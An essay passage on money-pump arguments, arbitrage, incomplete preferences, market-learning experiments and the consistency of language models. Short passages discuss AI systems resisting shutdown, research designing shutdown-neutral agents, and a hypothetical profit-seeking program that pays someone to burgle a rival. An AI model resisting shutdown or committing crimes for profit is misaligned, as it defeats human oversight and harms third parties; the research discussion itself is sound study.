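Besides asking dealers for quotes, the owner of a program with circular preferences could rewrite its trading rules so that no series of trades, with anyone, was sure to lose it money. But many agents also care about things that have no price, and rules for trading money claims don't determine how an agent ranks those.

### Prices that allow no sure profit

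Prices are safe, meaning they allow no sure profit, exactly when each possible state of the world can be given a positive weight so that every asset's price equals the weighted sum of its payoffs in those states. This is the arbitrage theorem, a basic result in finance.

Suppose ETH costs $2,000 today and will be worth either $2,400 or $1,800 tomorrow. Ignoring interest, a dollar in cash pays one dollar in both states, so the two weights must add up to 1. If q is the weight on a rise, the price of ETH requires

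2,400q + 1,800(1 − q) = 2,000

which gives q = 1/3. The same weights fix the price of everything else that depends only on tomorrow's ETH price. An option to buy one ETH tomorrow for $2,100 will be worth $300 after a rise and nothing after a fall, so it must cost $100.

If the program sells the option for $80, a trader can buy it, borrow half an ETH and sell that for $1,000. She puts $900 aside and keeps the remaining $20 whether the price of ETH rises or falls. If it rises, the $900 and the option's $300 are exactly enough to buy back half an ETH for $1,200. If it falls, half an ETH costs $900, so the money she put aside is exactly enough.

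The weights look like probabilities but need not be anyone's degrees of belief. An agent that thinks a rise and a fall equally likely will still use weights of 1/3 for the rise and 2/3 for the fall if it values an extra dollar twice as much after a fall. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out a separate condition, due to Echenique and Saito, that a person's investment choices must meet to be consistent with maximizing expected utility while being averse to risk. Checking that an agent's prices allow no sure profit does not check this condition.

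### A flawless trader with circular preferences

Imagine a conservation fund that lets a program handle its investments. The program accepts a trade only if

q · x + (1 − q) · y ≥ 0

where x is the fund's net gain if ETH rises and y is its net gain if ETH falls. If we add up any number of accepted trades, the totals also satisfy the inequality, so they can't both be negative. Nobody can make the fund lose money for sure.

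The fund must also decide which of three forests to protect. It prefers the pine forest to the oak, the oak to the beech, and the beech to the pine. These preferences are circular, but the proof still holds because the forests don't appear in the inequality. The fund will waste money if it keeps moving its rangers between them, like Omohundro's man driving between cities, but it loses nothing if it picks one forest and stays there.

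Now suppose the government lets conservation groups trade the right to protect each forest. The fund has the oak forest and will pay $1,000 for any swap it likes. It swaps oak for pine, pine for beech, and beech for oak, and ends up where it started with $3,000 less. No dollar values for the forests could justify all three payments, because they would have to satisfy

- pine ≥ oak + 1,000
- beech ≥ pine + 1,000
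- oak ≥ beech + 1,000

and adding these together gives 0 ≥ 3,000.

A trader can repeatedly exploit the fund's circular ranking only if all three forests are for sale. If the beech forest is a national park that nobody can transfer, the fund pays once to swap oak for pine and then keeps the pine forest, which it prefers. Even when all three are for sale, the fund can avoid these losses by refusing to trade forests, but its ranking stays circular.

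Gustafsson would call the ranking irrational even if nobody ever sold a forest. His argument requires only that a money pump be possible, because he thinks a person's rationality should not depend on which offers she happens to meet. He says he is not trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, but anyone who predicts that markets will remove such preferences does need to show this.

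### Thornley's argument

Some writers draw a much broader conclusion from the threat of sure losses. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) calls a system incoherent if someone can construct a sure loss against it, and treats expected utility as a consequence of this standard. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives theorems about consistent preferences as one reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility, but warns that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power.

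The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the theorem people have in mind doesn't exist. It would have to show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless its choices can be described as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The representation theorem derives a utility function from the four axioms, but it doesn't involve losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. Wald's complete class theorem, which Arbital relies on, connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

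Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. But she may find the two so hard to compare that she still has no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one cannot maximize expected utility, because no pair of numbers can represent the gap.

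A gap in someone's preferences seems to leave her open to exploitation. The collector has the egg, and a dealer offers her the album for it. He then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and end up with the same egg and a dollar less.

But she can refuse the second offer without going against her preferences. Thornley suggests that she follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg, and the egg minus a dollar is worse, so she keeps the album.

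If she knows the offers in advance and her strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes her act against her preferences. She will give up the egg only if doing so can lead to something no worse than the egg, such as the album. Suppose the rule later forbids some option C because it is worse than the egg. She cannot prefer C to the album, because by transitivity she would then prefer the egg to the album, and the album is no worse than the egg.

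Safe trading doesn't require complete preferences, even about money. Suppose the conservation fund's program has a range of weights for a rise in ETH, from 0.25 to 0.4, instead of a single weight. It pays at most 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 after a rise, sells such a ticket for at least 40 cents, and does nothing at prices in between. Every trade it accepts satisfies the inequality for all the weights in that range, so it can't suffer a sure loss either.

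### What Thornley's critics say

Some critics objected to Thornley's wording because they use "coherence theorem" for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behavior to some kind of consistency, and many such results exist. Thornley replied that the label doesn't matter, because the argument for expected-utility maximizers depends on the specific theorem that is missing. Other critics expected agents to be only consistent enough, and said that an agent with a gap in its preferences about something trivial would still behave almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer. That is true of small gaps, but Thornley's argument doesn't require the gaps to be small.

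A more practical objection is that real agents don't know what they will be offered. The collector can refuse the dealer's second offer without foresight, since she only has to remember the egg. A program that lost its record of past trades in a crash would not have this protection. But even with a record, the rule can fail when an offer is unexpected. Suppose she turns down $40 to take a gamble that pays $100 or $10, and it pays $10. Someone then offers to swap her $10 for $20. Both amounts are worse than the $40 she turned down, so the rule, read literally, forbids her to choose either.

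*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) fixes this by comparing whole plans. From the plans it still finds acceptable, an agent picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. Taking the gamble and accepting the $20 if it pays badly is better than taking the gamble and refusing the $20, so the collector accepts. Petersen proves that an agent without circular preferences who chooses this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results.

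Critics also said that an agent following such a rule will look more and more as if its preferences were complete. Once the collector has exchanged the egg for the album, she will refuse every offer of the egg minus a dollar, as would someone who prefers albums. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. When it sets off toward the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat the hay, but it could just as well have set off toward the water. If options appear that the agent had never considered, the rule can fill in some of the gaps in its preferences over time. Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps it can fill and shows that some always remain.

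### Trading by unanimous consent

The company board whose preferences were circular made its decisions by majority vote. A group that acts only by unanimous consent avoids such circles, because each change it accepts must leave at least one member better off and none worse off, so a series of changes can't bring it back to where it started. But its preferences have gaps, because it can't rank two options when its members disagree about which is better.

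*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two that chooses pizza toppings. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms. Either can veto a trade, so they keep whichever pizza they already have. Nobody can exploit the committee, even though no single utility function describes its preferences. Wentworth argues that a committee with enough vetoing members can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. He applies the idea to financial markets, where traders never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market as a whole has no preference between distributions of wealth.

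Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he retracted the claim that such a group is safe from dominated strategies. Suppose John and David value three toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David have a mushroom pizza. They both prefer pepperoni, which they can get by swapping the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. But John vetoes the first swap and David would veto the second, so they stay with mushroom. If each promises in advance not to use his veto, both gain.

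Such a contract can still work when one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that over 100 evenings, John and David get 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one half each time. On average, they have anchovy as often as before, but they have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 30 evenings, which is worth 30 points to each of them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them and become a single utility maximizer.

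Thornley replied that the trouble comes from considering each swap separately. If John and David looked ahead, they could see that the two swaps together lead to pepperoni, and accept both without a contract. If they can't look ahead, they won't know what they missed, so they will have no reason to change.

The owner of a trading program might notice what it was missing and rewrite its preferences. But Thornley shows that filling in a gap doesn't always help. Suppose a shortsighted agent cannot compare A with B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, taking B would lead to an improved version of A, so the agent misses out if it takes A. In the other, taking A would lead to an improved version of B, so it misses out if it takes B. If it takes A with probability p, its chance of missing out is

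0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. A fixed preference for A or B would not reduce it.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can also slow the growth of its resources, even if it never follows a dominated strategy. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that they have no reason to resist. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines agents that Cullen and colleagues trained this way to collect coins in a simple game. In his example, the game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while an agent trained to be neutral about the game's length picks the longer game only half the time. The loss has no limit, since a designer can add any number of coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game. If the coins were investment capital, the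 ordinary agent would eventually own most of it, even though nobody had exploited the neutral one.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson accepts that the dealer's two offers are a poor way to exploit the collector, since she may simply keep the album. He has a more elaborate scheme in which, he argues, she must pay. She starts with the egg and knows the whole schedule:

1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg, which ends the trading.
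2. If she declines, she can pay $2 to keep the egg, which also ends the trading.
3. If she declines again, she can swap the egg for the album, which ends the trading too.
4. If she declines once more, she can either keep the egg for nothing or swap it for the album and pay $1.

Gustafsson assumes that she takes precautions, meaning that she avoids a later choice that might leave her worse off and cannot leave her better off. At step 4, she might choose the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album. The free egg is not better than the album, so she would take the album at step 3.

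At step 2, she therefore faces a choice between the egg less $2 and the album. She can't compare them, so she might choose either. If she declines at step 1, she might end up with the egg less $2, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg without paying anything by declining every offer.

The collector could avoid exploitation by planning to decline every offer and keep the egg, then sticking to that plan. At step 4, she would have no preference for breaking it. Gustafsson agrees that this would block his argument if rationality required her to stick to the plan, but he denies that it does. The offers she declined are gone by step 4, and he thinks only the options still open should matter. Taking the album less a dollar would then be no more irrational than keeping the egg.

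Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent can lose money this way only if it accepts the trades. A programmer can make a program stick to its plans whether or not abandoning them would be irrational, and the program will keep the egg without paying anything. His scheme is therefore better evidence about the standards of rationality than about which agents will lose money.

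Without completeness, much of the money-pump case for expected utility is in doubt. Gustafsson relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence. His argument against circular preferences doesn't need it, so the fund can still be exploited through its ranking of the forests once someone can sell them.

### Paying for tiny chances

Even when an agent's preferences are complete, there is still no true money pump against violations of continuity, as Bales noted. Besides the agent that pays a penny to avoid the smallest risk, Gustafsson considers one that will pay a fixed sum for any chance of a prize, however small. Someone who valued a cure for her illness infinitely more than money would pay $1 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. A seller could collect $1 million from a million such buyers, with only about one chance in a million of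 having to supply a cure.

One of the buyers might be cured, so they don't face a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson calls his case "almost a money-pump argument" and concedes that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the rule against accepting a sure loss. Bales doubts that such an agent would be easy to exploit in practice. Before paying, it would ask whether the seller was lying and whether the money could buy a better chance elsewhere.

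*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) shows what remains without continuity. If an agent's preferences meet a standard of coherence modeled on de Finetti's, they can be extended to a complete ranking with a utility for every option. But the utilities may include infinitely large or infinitely small numbers. The conservation fund, for example, could have the utility

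u = a + εb

where a measures how well the forests are doing, b is the fund's money, and ε is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. It would never accept the slightest extra risk to a forest for any amount of money. Between investments that left the forests equally safe, it would choose exactly like an agent that cared only about money.

Some researchers want AI systems to depart from the standard axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for preferences that leave some options unranked and for utilities under which some outcomes matter infinitely more than others. One of its aims is a system for which blocking a shutdown that people want is always a dominated choice.

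### Agents that care how they trade

An agent can also trade profitably without valuing money. Suppose one program chooses the trade that maximizes its expected profit. A second program assigns a utility of 1 to doing what the first would do and 0 to doing anything else. It makes the same trades and earns the same profits, but its utility depends only on its own actions.

A designer can then add rules against certain trades. The designer could first train a program purely to seek profit, then train a second program to copy it except where it would break a rule. Whenever the first program would make an illegal trade, the second could assign a utility of 1 to making no trade. If illegal trades would have brought in 3 percent of the first program's profits, the second would earn 97 percent as much. A rule against sandwich attacks would cost most traders even less, since attackers keep so little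 of what they take. Training two programs might roughly double the training cost.

Two such programs could have the same trading record and behave very differently outside the market. The profit-seeker might pay someone to burgle a rival's office, while the other might not, because its utility depends on its own actions and its designer could also forbid burglary.

### Whether the aversion to losses has to spread

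In an online discussion of money pumps, a commenter asked who would ever exploit a superintelligent AI. The commenter suggested that it might be exploited in financial markets, but asked whether an AI that learned to avoid exploitation there would need to do the same for all its preferences.

The aversion doesn't logically have to spread to other preferences, because the conservation fund is safe in every money trade and still ranks the forests in a circle. It could spread for other reasons, for example if the fund used the same procedure to compare forests as to compare investments, and experiments can test whether consistency carries over in this way. The commenter also pointed out that the fund has a reason to stay inconsistent. To become consistent, it would have to give up at least one of its three preferences, and as long as nobody sells forests, this wouldn't prevent any trading losses.

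## Whether consistency learned in markets carries over to other choices

The conservation fund can trade money safely forever without ranking its forests any more consistently. But a person who loses money through one inconsistency may start to check her other choices too. Economists have looked for this effect by exposing people to money pumps or markets and then testing them on a different task.

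### A student meets a money pump

Most of these experiments concern preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic, the psychologists who first reported the pattern, recorded an interview with a student who had considered two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | His latest price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
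| A | 11 in 36, for 1,600 points | 25 in 36, for 150 points | 550 points |
| B | 35 in 36, for 400 points | 1 in 36, for 100 points | 400 points |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B all three times but priced A higher each time. This made his preferences circular, since he preferred B to A, A to 401 points, and 401 points to B.

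Sarah Lichtenstein talked him through the consequences. In a hypothetical series of trades, he bought A from her for 550 points, swapped it for B, and sold B back to her for 401, which left him 149 points poorer. He saw at once that he was losing and asked with a laugh how many times they were going to go through this.

Even so, he could not make his answers consistent by the end of the interview. He could have cut his price for A to 399, but he thought the bet was worth more than that. He could also have chosen A over B, but he knew he would be happier playing B. A real exploiter might have taken 149 points from this student once, but probably not twice, and the student's preferences would have stayed the same.

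### What people learn from losing money

The student lost only imaginary points, but in 1990 Chu and Chu made people with inconsistent answers lose real money by forcing them to carry out the losing trades. Summarizing the results in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report that people who lost money every time they reversed a preference soon stopped doing so, and that they also avoided reversals between new pairs of bets.

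Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people made fewer preference reversals after a market had penalised their inconsistent choices, even when the later choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. This is the best experimental support for the idea that consistency learned through losing money carries over to choices about things without a price.

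However, people became more consistent mainly by lowering the value they put on the long shot, the bet with a small chance of a big prize. Learning to value long shots less is enough to remove a preference reversal, but it would not help the conservation fund, whose circular ranking of forests involves neither prices nor probabilities.

A 2007 follow-up by Cherry and Shogren supports the same conclusion. After a money pump, people also lowered their prices for unlikely prizes that they considered separately, with no second bet to be inconsistent with. Hypothetical examples of money pumps had similar effects to real ones, so people didn't have to lose money to learn.

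*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two experiments with repeated auctions in which people cut their bids after bad results. A moderate amount of market experience eliminated the usual reversals, in which people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. With more experience, people began to make the opposite mistake, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet. If people had been learning consistency from the market, more experience should not have produced a new inconsistency.

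Another experiment reduced reversals without a market. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman recruited 77 people on a university campus and let 42 of them watch each bet played ten times before making any decisions. The safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Among people who chose the safer bet and priced the two differently, 9 of 16 in the control group priced the long shot higher, compared with 7 of the 26 who had watched the demonstration.

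The groups are small. Despite the improvement after the demonstration, people who chose the safer bet asked $5.16 for it on average, although it could never pay more than $4. A few people who filled in the price list strangely may have partly raised this average, since Kim and Hoffman recorded some of them as asking the maximum of $9.99. Still, a person can rank two bets consistently and misjudge what either is worth.

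### Markets that don't run money pumps

Ehmke and Shogren (2008), in *Experimental methods for environment and development economics*, state the optimistic view of such results, that people become more rational when they deal with people or institutions that reward consistent choices and punish inconsistent ones. (Shogren also worked on the spillover experiments.) Loomes and colleagues doubt that ordinary markets do this. An experimenter who pumps people for money shows them their mistake within minutes, but outside the laboratory hardly anyone except confidence tricksters does this. People probably resist tricksters by following simple rules, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door or by email, rather than by making their preferences consistent. These rules protect the people who follow them, whatever their preferences are.

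Even in a market without money pumps, traders can learn through what Loomes and colleagues call market discipline, the tendency to correct mistakes that have cost them something. Suppose a woman thinks a lottery ticket is worth £3 to her but bids £5 in an auction where all the winners pay the same price. If the price is £4, she overpays by £1 and will probably bid less next time. If it is £6, she buys nothing, and if it is £2, she gets a bargain. She makes the same mistake in all three cases, but only overpaying gives her a reason to correct it.

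Loomes and colleagues ran auctions with 175 students in 33 groups to see which mistakes a market corrects. One bet, a long shot, gave a 19 percent chance of £18, and the other, safer bet gave an 81 percent chance of £4. Each group bought and sold both bets in separate auctions of six rounds each, and at the end every student chose between the two bets.

The experiment looked for two inconsistencies, preference reversal and the habit of demanding much more to give up a bet than one would pay to get it.

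Earlier studies found that the gap between sellers' demands and buyers' bids shrinks with practice, but many of them set the price near the highest bid when people were buying and near the lowest demand when people were selling. If people drift toward the last price they saw, the gap will shrink in such auctions even if nobody has learned anything. Loomes and colleagues avoided this by using the middle bid or demand as the price.

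| | First round | Sixth round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between selling and buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between selling and buying price, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Usual reversals, by selling prices | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversals, by selling prices | 10 | 19 |
| Usual reversals, by buying prices | 39 | 41 |
| Opposite reversals, by buying prices | 10 | 12 |

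The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and it almost disappeared among the traders whose bids set the market price. Total preference reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 measured by selling prices and from 49 to 53 measured by buying prices.

The traders closest to the market price should have learned the most, because a small mistake can decide whether they trade. By the sixth round, 29 percent of the sellers in this position still made the usual reversal, compared with 24 percent of all students.

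Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two inconsistencies have different causes. Some people bid low and ask high because they are used to haggling, and they stop once they understand that it doesn't help in the auction. Reversals may arise because people price a bet by starting from the prize and not reducing it enough for the risk. This favors the long shot, and people can't learn from the auction that they are doing it. In the sixth round, students were still willing to pay up to £3.61 on average for the long shot and asked £4.14 to sell it, although its average payout was £3.42.

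The experiment lasted only about an hour, and nobody played the bets between rounds, so a student who had overpaid for the long shot didn't see it lose. People might learn more from years of trading. But Loomes and colleagues cite a 2002 finding by the economist John List that even professional sports-card dealers made a "more is less" error, valuing a bundle less than a smaller one it contains.

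Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, find little evidence that inconsistency harms people, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. Both findings fit these auctions. A student who chooses the safer bet and overprices the long shot loses nothing by doing both unless someone makes her trade one bet for the other.

Habits formed in a market can also carry over to situations where they no longer fit. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion* (Lindsay, 2008), people traded lotteries, sometimes with equal information and sometimes with some traders knowing more than others. When the conditions switched, people did not immediately adjust their behavior, and Lindsay concludes that they were following rules of thumb. For example, an uninformed trader who has learned to bid low against better-informed rivals might keep doing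 so when everyone has the same information.

### Children, sports cards and snacks

The experiments so far taught people with gambles and then tested them on gambles. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) instead tested whether trading sports cards makes children more consistent when choosing snacks. They ran the study with children aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall that hosted card shows.

Each child received 11 sheets of paper, chose one combination of juice boxes and bags of chips from each, and got the snacks they had chosen on one of the sheets. List and Millimet checked the choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a consistency rule economists use when they can see what people choose but not what they want.

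For example, suppose a child picks four juices and one bag of chips when she could have had two of each. On another sheet, she picks two of each when she could have had five juices and one bag. Her first choice implies that she likes four juices and one bag at least as much as two of each. Five juices and one bag should be better still, yet she turned them down for two of each. The rule also rules out longer chains of choices that contradict each other. If a child never breaks it, some utility function fits all her choices.

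In this first test, more than 70 percent of the children who already took part in the card market were fully consistent, compared with about 30 percent of the others. But children who like trading may be more careful to begin with. List and Millimet therefore gave about half of the other children $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to trade, alternating hourly between giving them out and not. Seven months later they tested the children again, with gum and candy bars.

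The children who had received cards and traded them broke the rule 2.85 times on average, compared with 3.78 times for those who had received none and stayed out of the market. A difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.32).

Comparing each child with her own earlier score gives stronger evidence. The new traders committed 1.93 fewer violations than before, while the others committed 0.09 more, a difference of 2.02 (p = 0.08). Children who became regular traders improved by 3.58 violations, and those who only traded away their gifts improved by 0.43. The children chose whether to keep trading, so the regular traders may have differed in other ways.

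Some children also ignored the plan. Two who received cards never traded them, and eight who received none joined the market anyway. List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, calculated the range of possible effects, given what these children might have done otherwise. If every child gained trading experience, the share with at least one violation could fall by as much as 29 percentage points or rise by as much as 1.6. The share who improved between the tests would rise by 6.4 to 36.9 points. Trading may therefore have helped children become more consistent, but its effect on how consistent they ended up is uncertain.

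A bigger problem is that only 73 of the 219 children came back. About 38 percent of those who had received cards returned, compared with 28 percent of the rest. The second test took place at another card show, which may have attracted the children who had enjoyed trading most.

List and Millimet later published a version with data from more than 800 people, and they again conclude that markets encourage this kind of consistency. The children also became more consistent with age, by about half a violation a year, whether or not they traded.

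In a separate experiment, List and Millimet had children bargain with sellers. Even when all the children were inconsistent, prices soon settled where supply met demand, as economic theory predicts. But sellers took more of the gains from trade when the children were inexperienced and inconsistent than when they were experienced and consistent. Inconsistency may therefore have reduced the children's share without a money pump, although inexperience could also explain the difference.

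Markets can change how people behave elsewhere without making them more consistent. Ehmke and Shogren describe research on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who cared only about money would make and accept very small offers. A 2001 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that behavior departed further from this prediction in communities closer to markets. Offering a stranger half the money is consistent for someone who values fairness, so contact with markets may have changed what these people wanted.

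### Language models without a market

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to be exploitable, with their stated probabilities open to a Dutch book and their choices to a money pump. His reason is that a language model predicts which word is likely to come next. When someone asks it for a probability or a choice, its answer reflects which words are likely to follow the question, not a calculation of what would serve a goal.

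The company board whose majority votes ran in a circle shows how this could happen. If a model learned from equal amounts of writing by the board's members, Alice, Bob and Carol, and always gave the most common answer, it would state the board's circular preferences even though each member was consistent.

The circle in this example comes from mixing the writers. A model that perfectly imitated Alice alone would be as consistent as she is. Developers also train models by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, so current systems do more than imitate text. Goldstein's argument gives a reason to expect inconsistency, but researchers would have to measure how much remains after training.

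In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked how well a single utility function fitted the answers. More capable models were more consistent. The largest models had circular preferences among less than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random.

Even a rate that low leaves room for exploitation. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so a 1 percent rate would mean about 207,000 circular preferences. Many would probably involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, so an exploiter could charge very little for each swap. The exploiter would also need a way to supply the outcomes.

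Critics question whether such answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express can change a great deal with the format of the question. A forced choice also hides cases where a model cannot compare the options, because it has to pick one anyway.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave one of OpenAI's models a test much like the children's. The model divided budgets between options involving risk, time, other people and food. It was more consistent than human subjects, but its score changed when the researchers reworded the choices. The model is now several generations old, and later ones have probably improved.

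In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues measured how much an arbitrageur could make by betting against a model's probability forecasts on related questions. Models that left less room for arbitrage also tended to forecast more accurately.

These models became more consistent without having to lose money in a market. General training seems to have been enough, much as the children improved with age. A consistent AI trader is therefore weak evidence that markets produce consistency, since it may have been just as consistent before its first trade. Markets could still have influenced it indirectly, because models learn from text that explains money pumps and arbitrage. Hypothetical examples were enough to change people's answers in Cherry and Shogren's experiment.

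A researcher could test for carryover directly with two copies of the same model. She would train one on trades that punish circular preferences among tokens, and give the other the same amount of practice without the punishment. She would then ask both to rank forests, holidays or medical treatments, in several formats. If the first copy became more consistent only about tokens, its training would not have carried over to other choices. If it also became more consistent about forests, she would need to check whether it had learned to avoid circular preferences in general or had only become more careful about answering questions.
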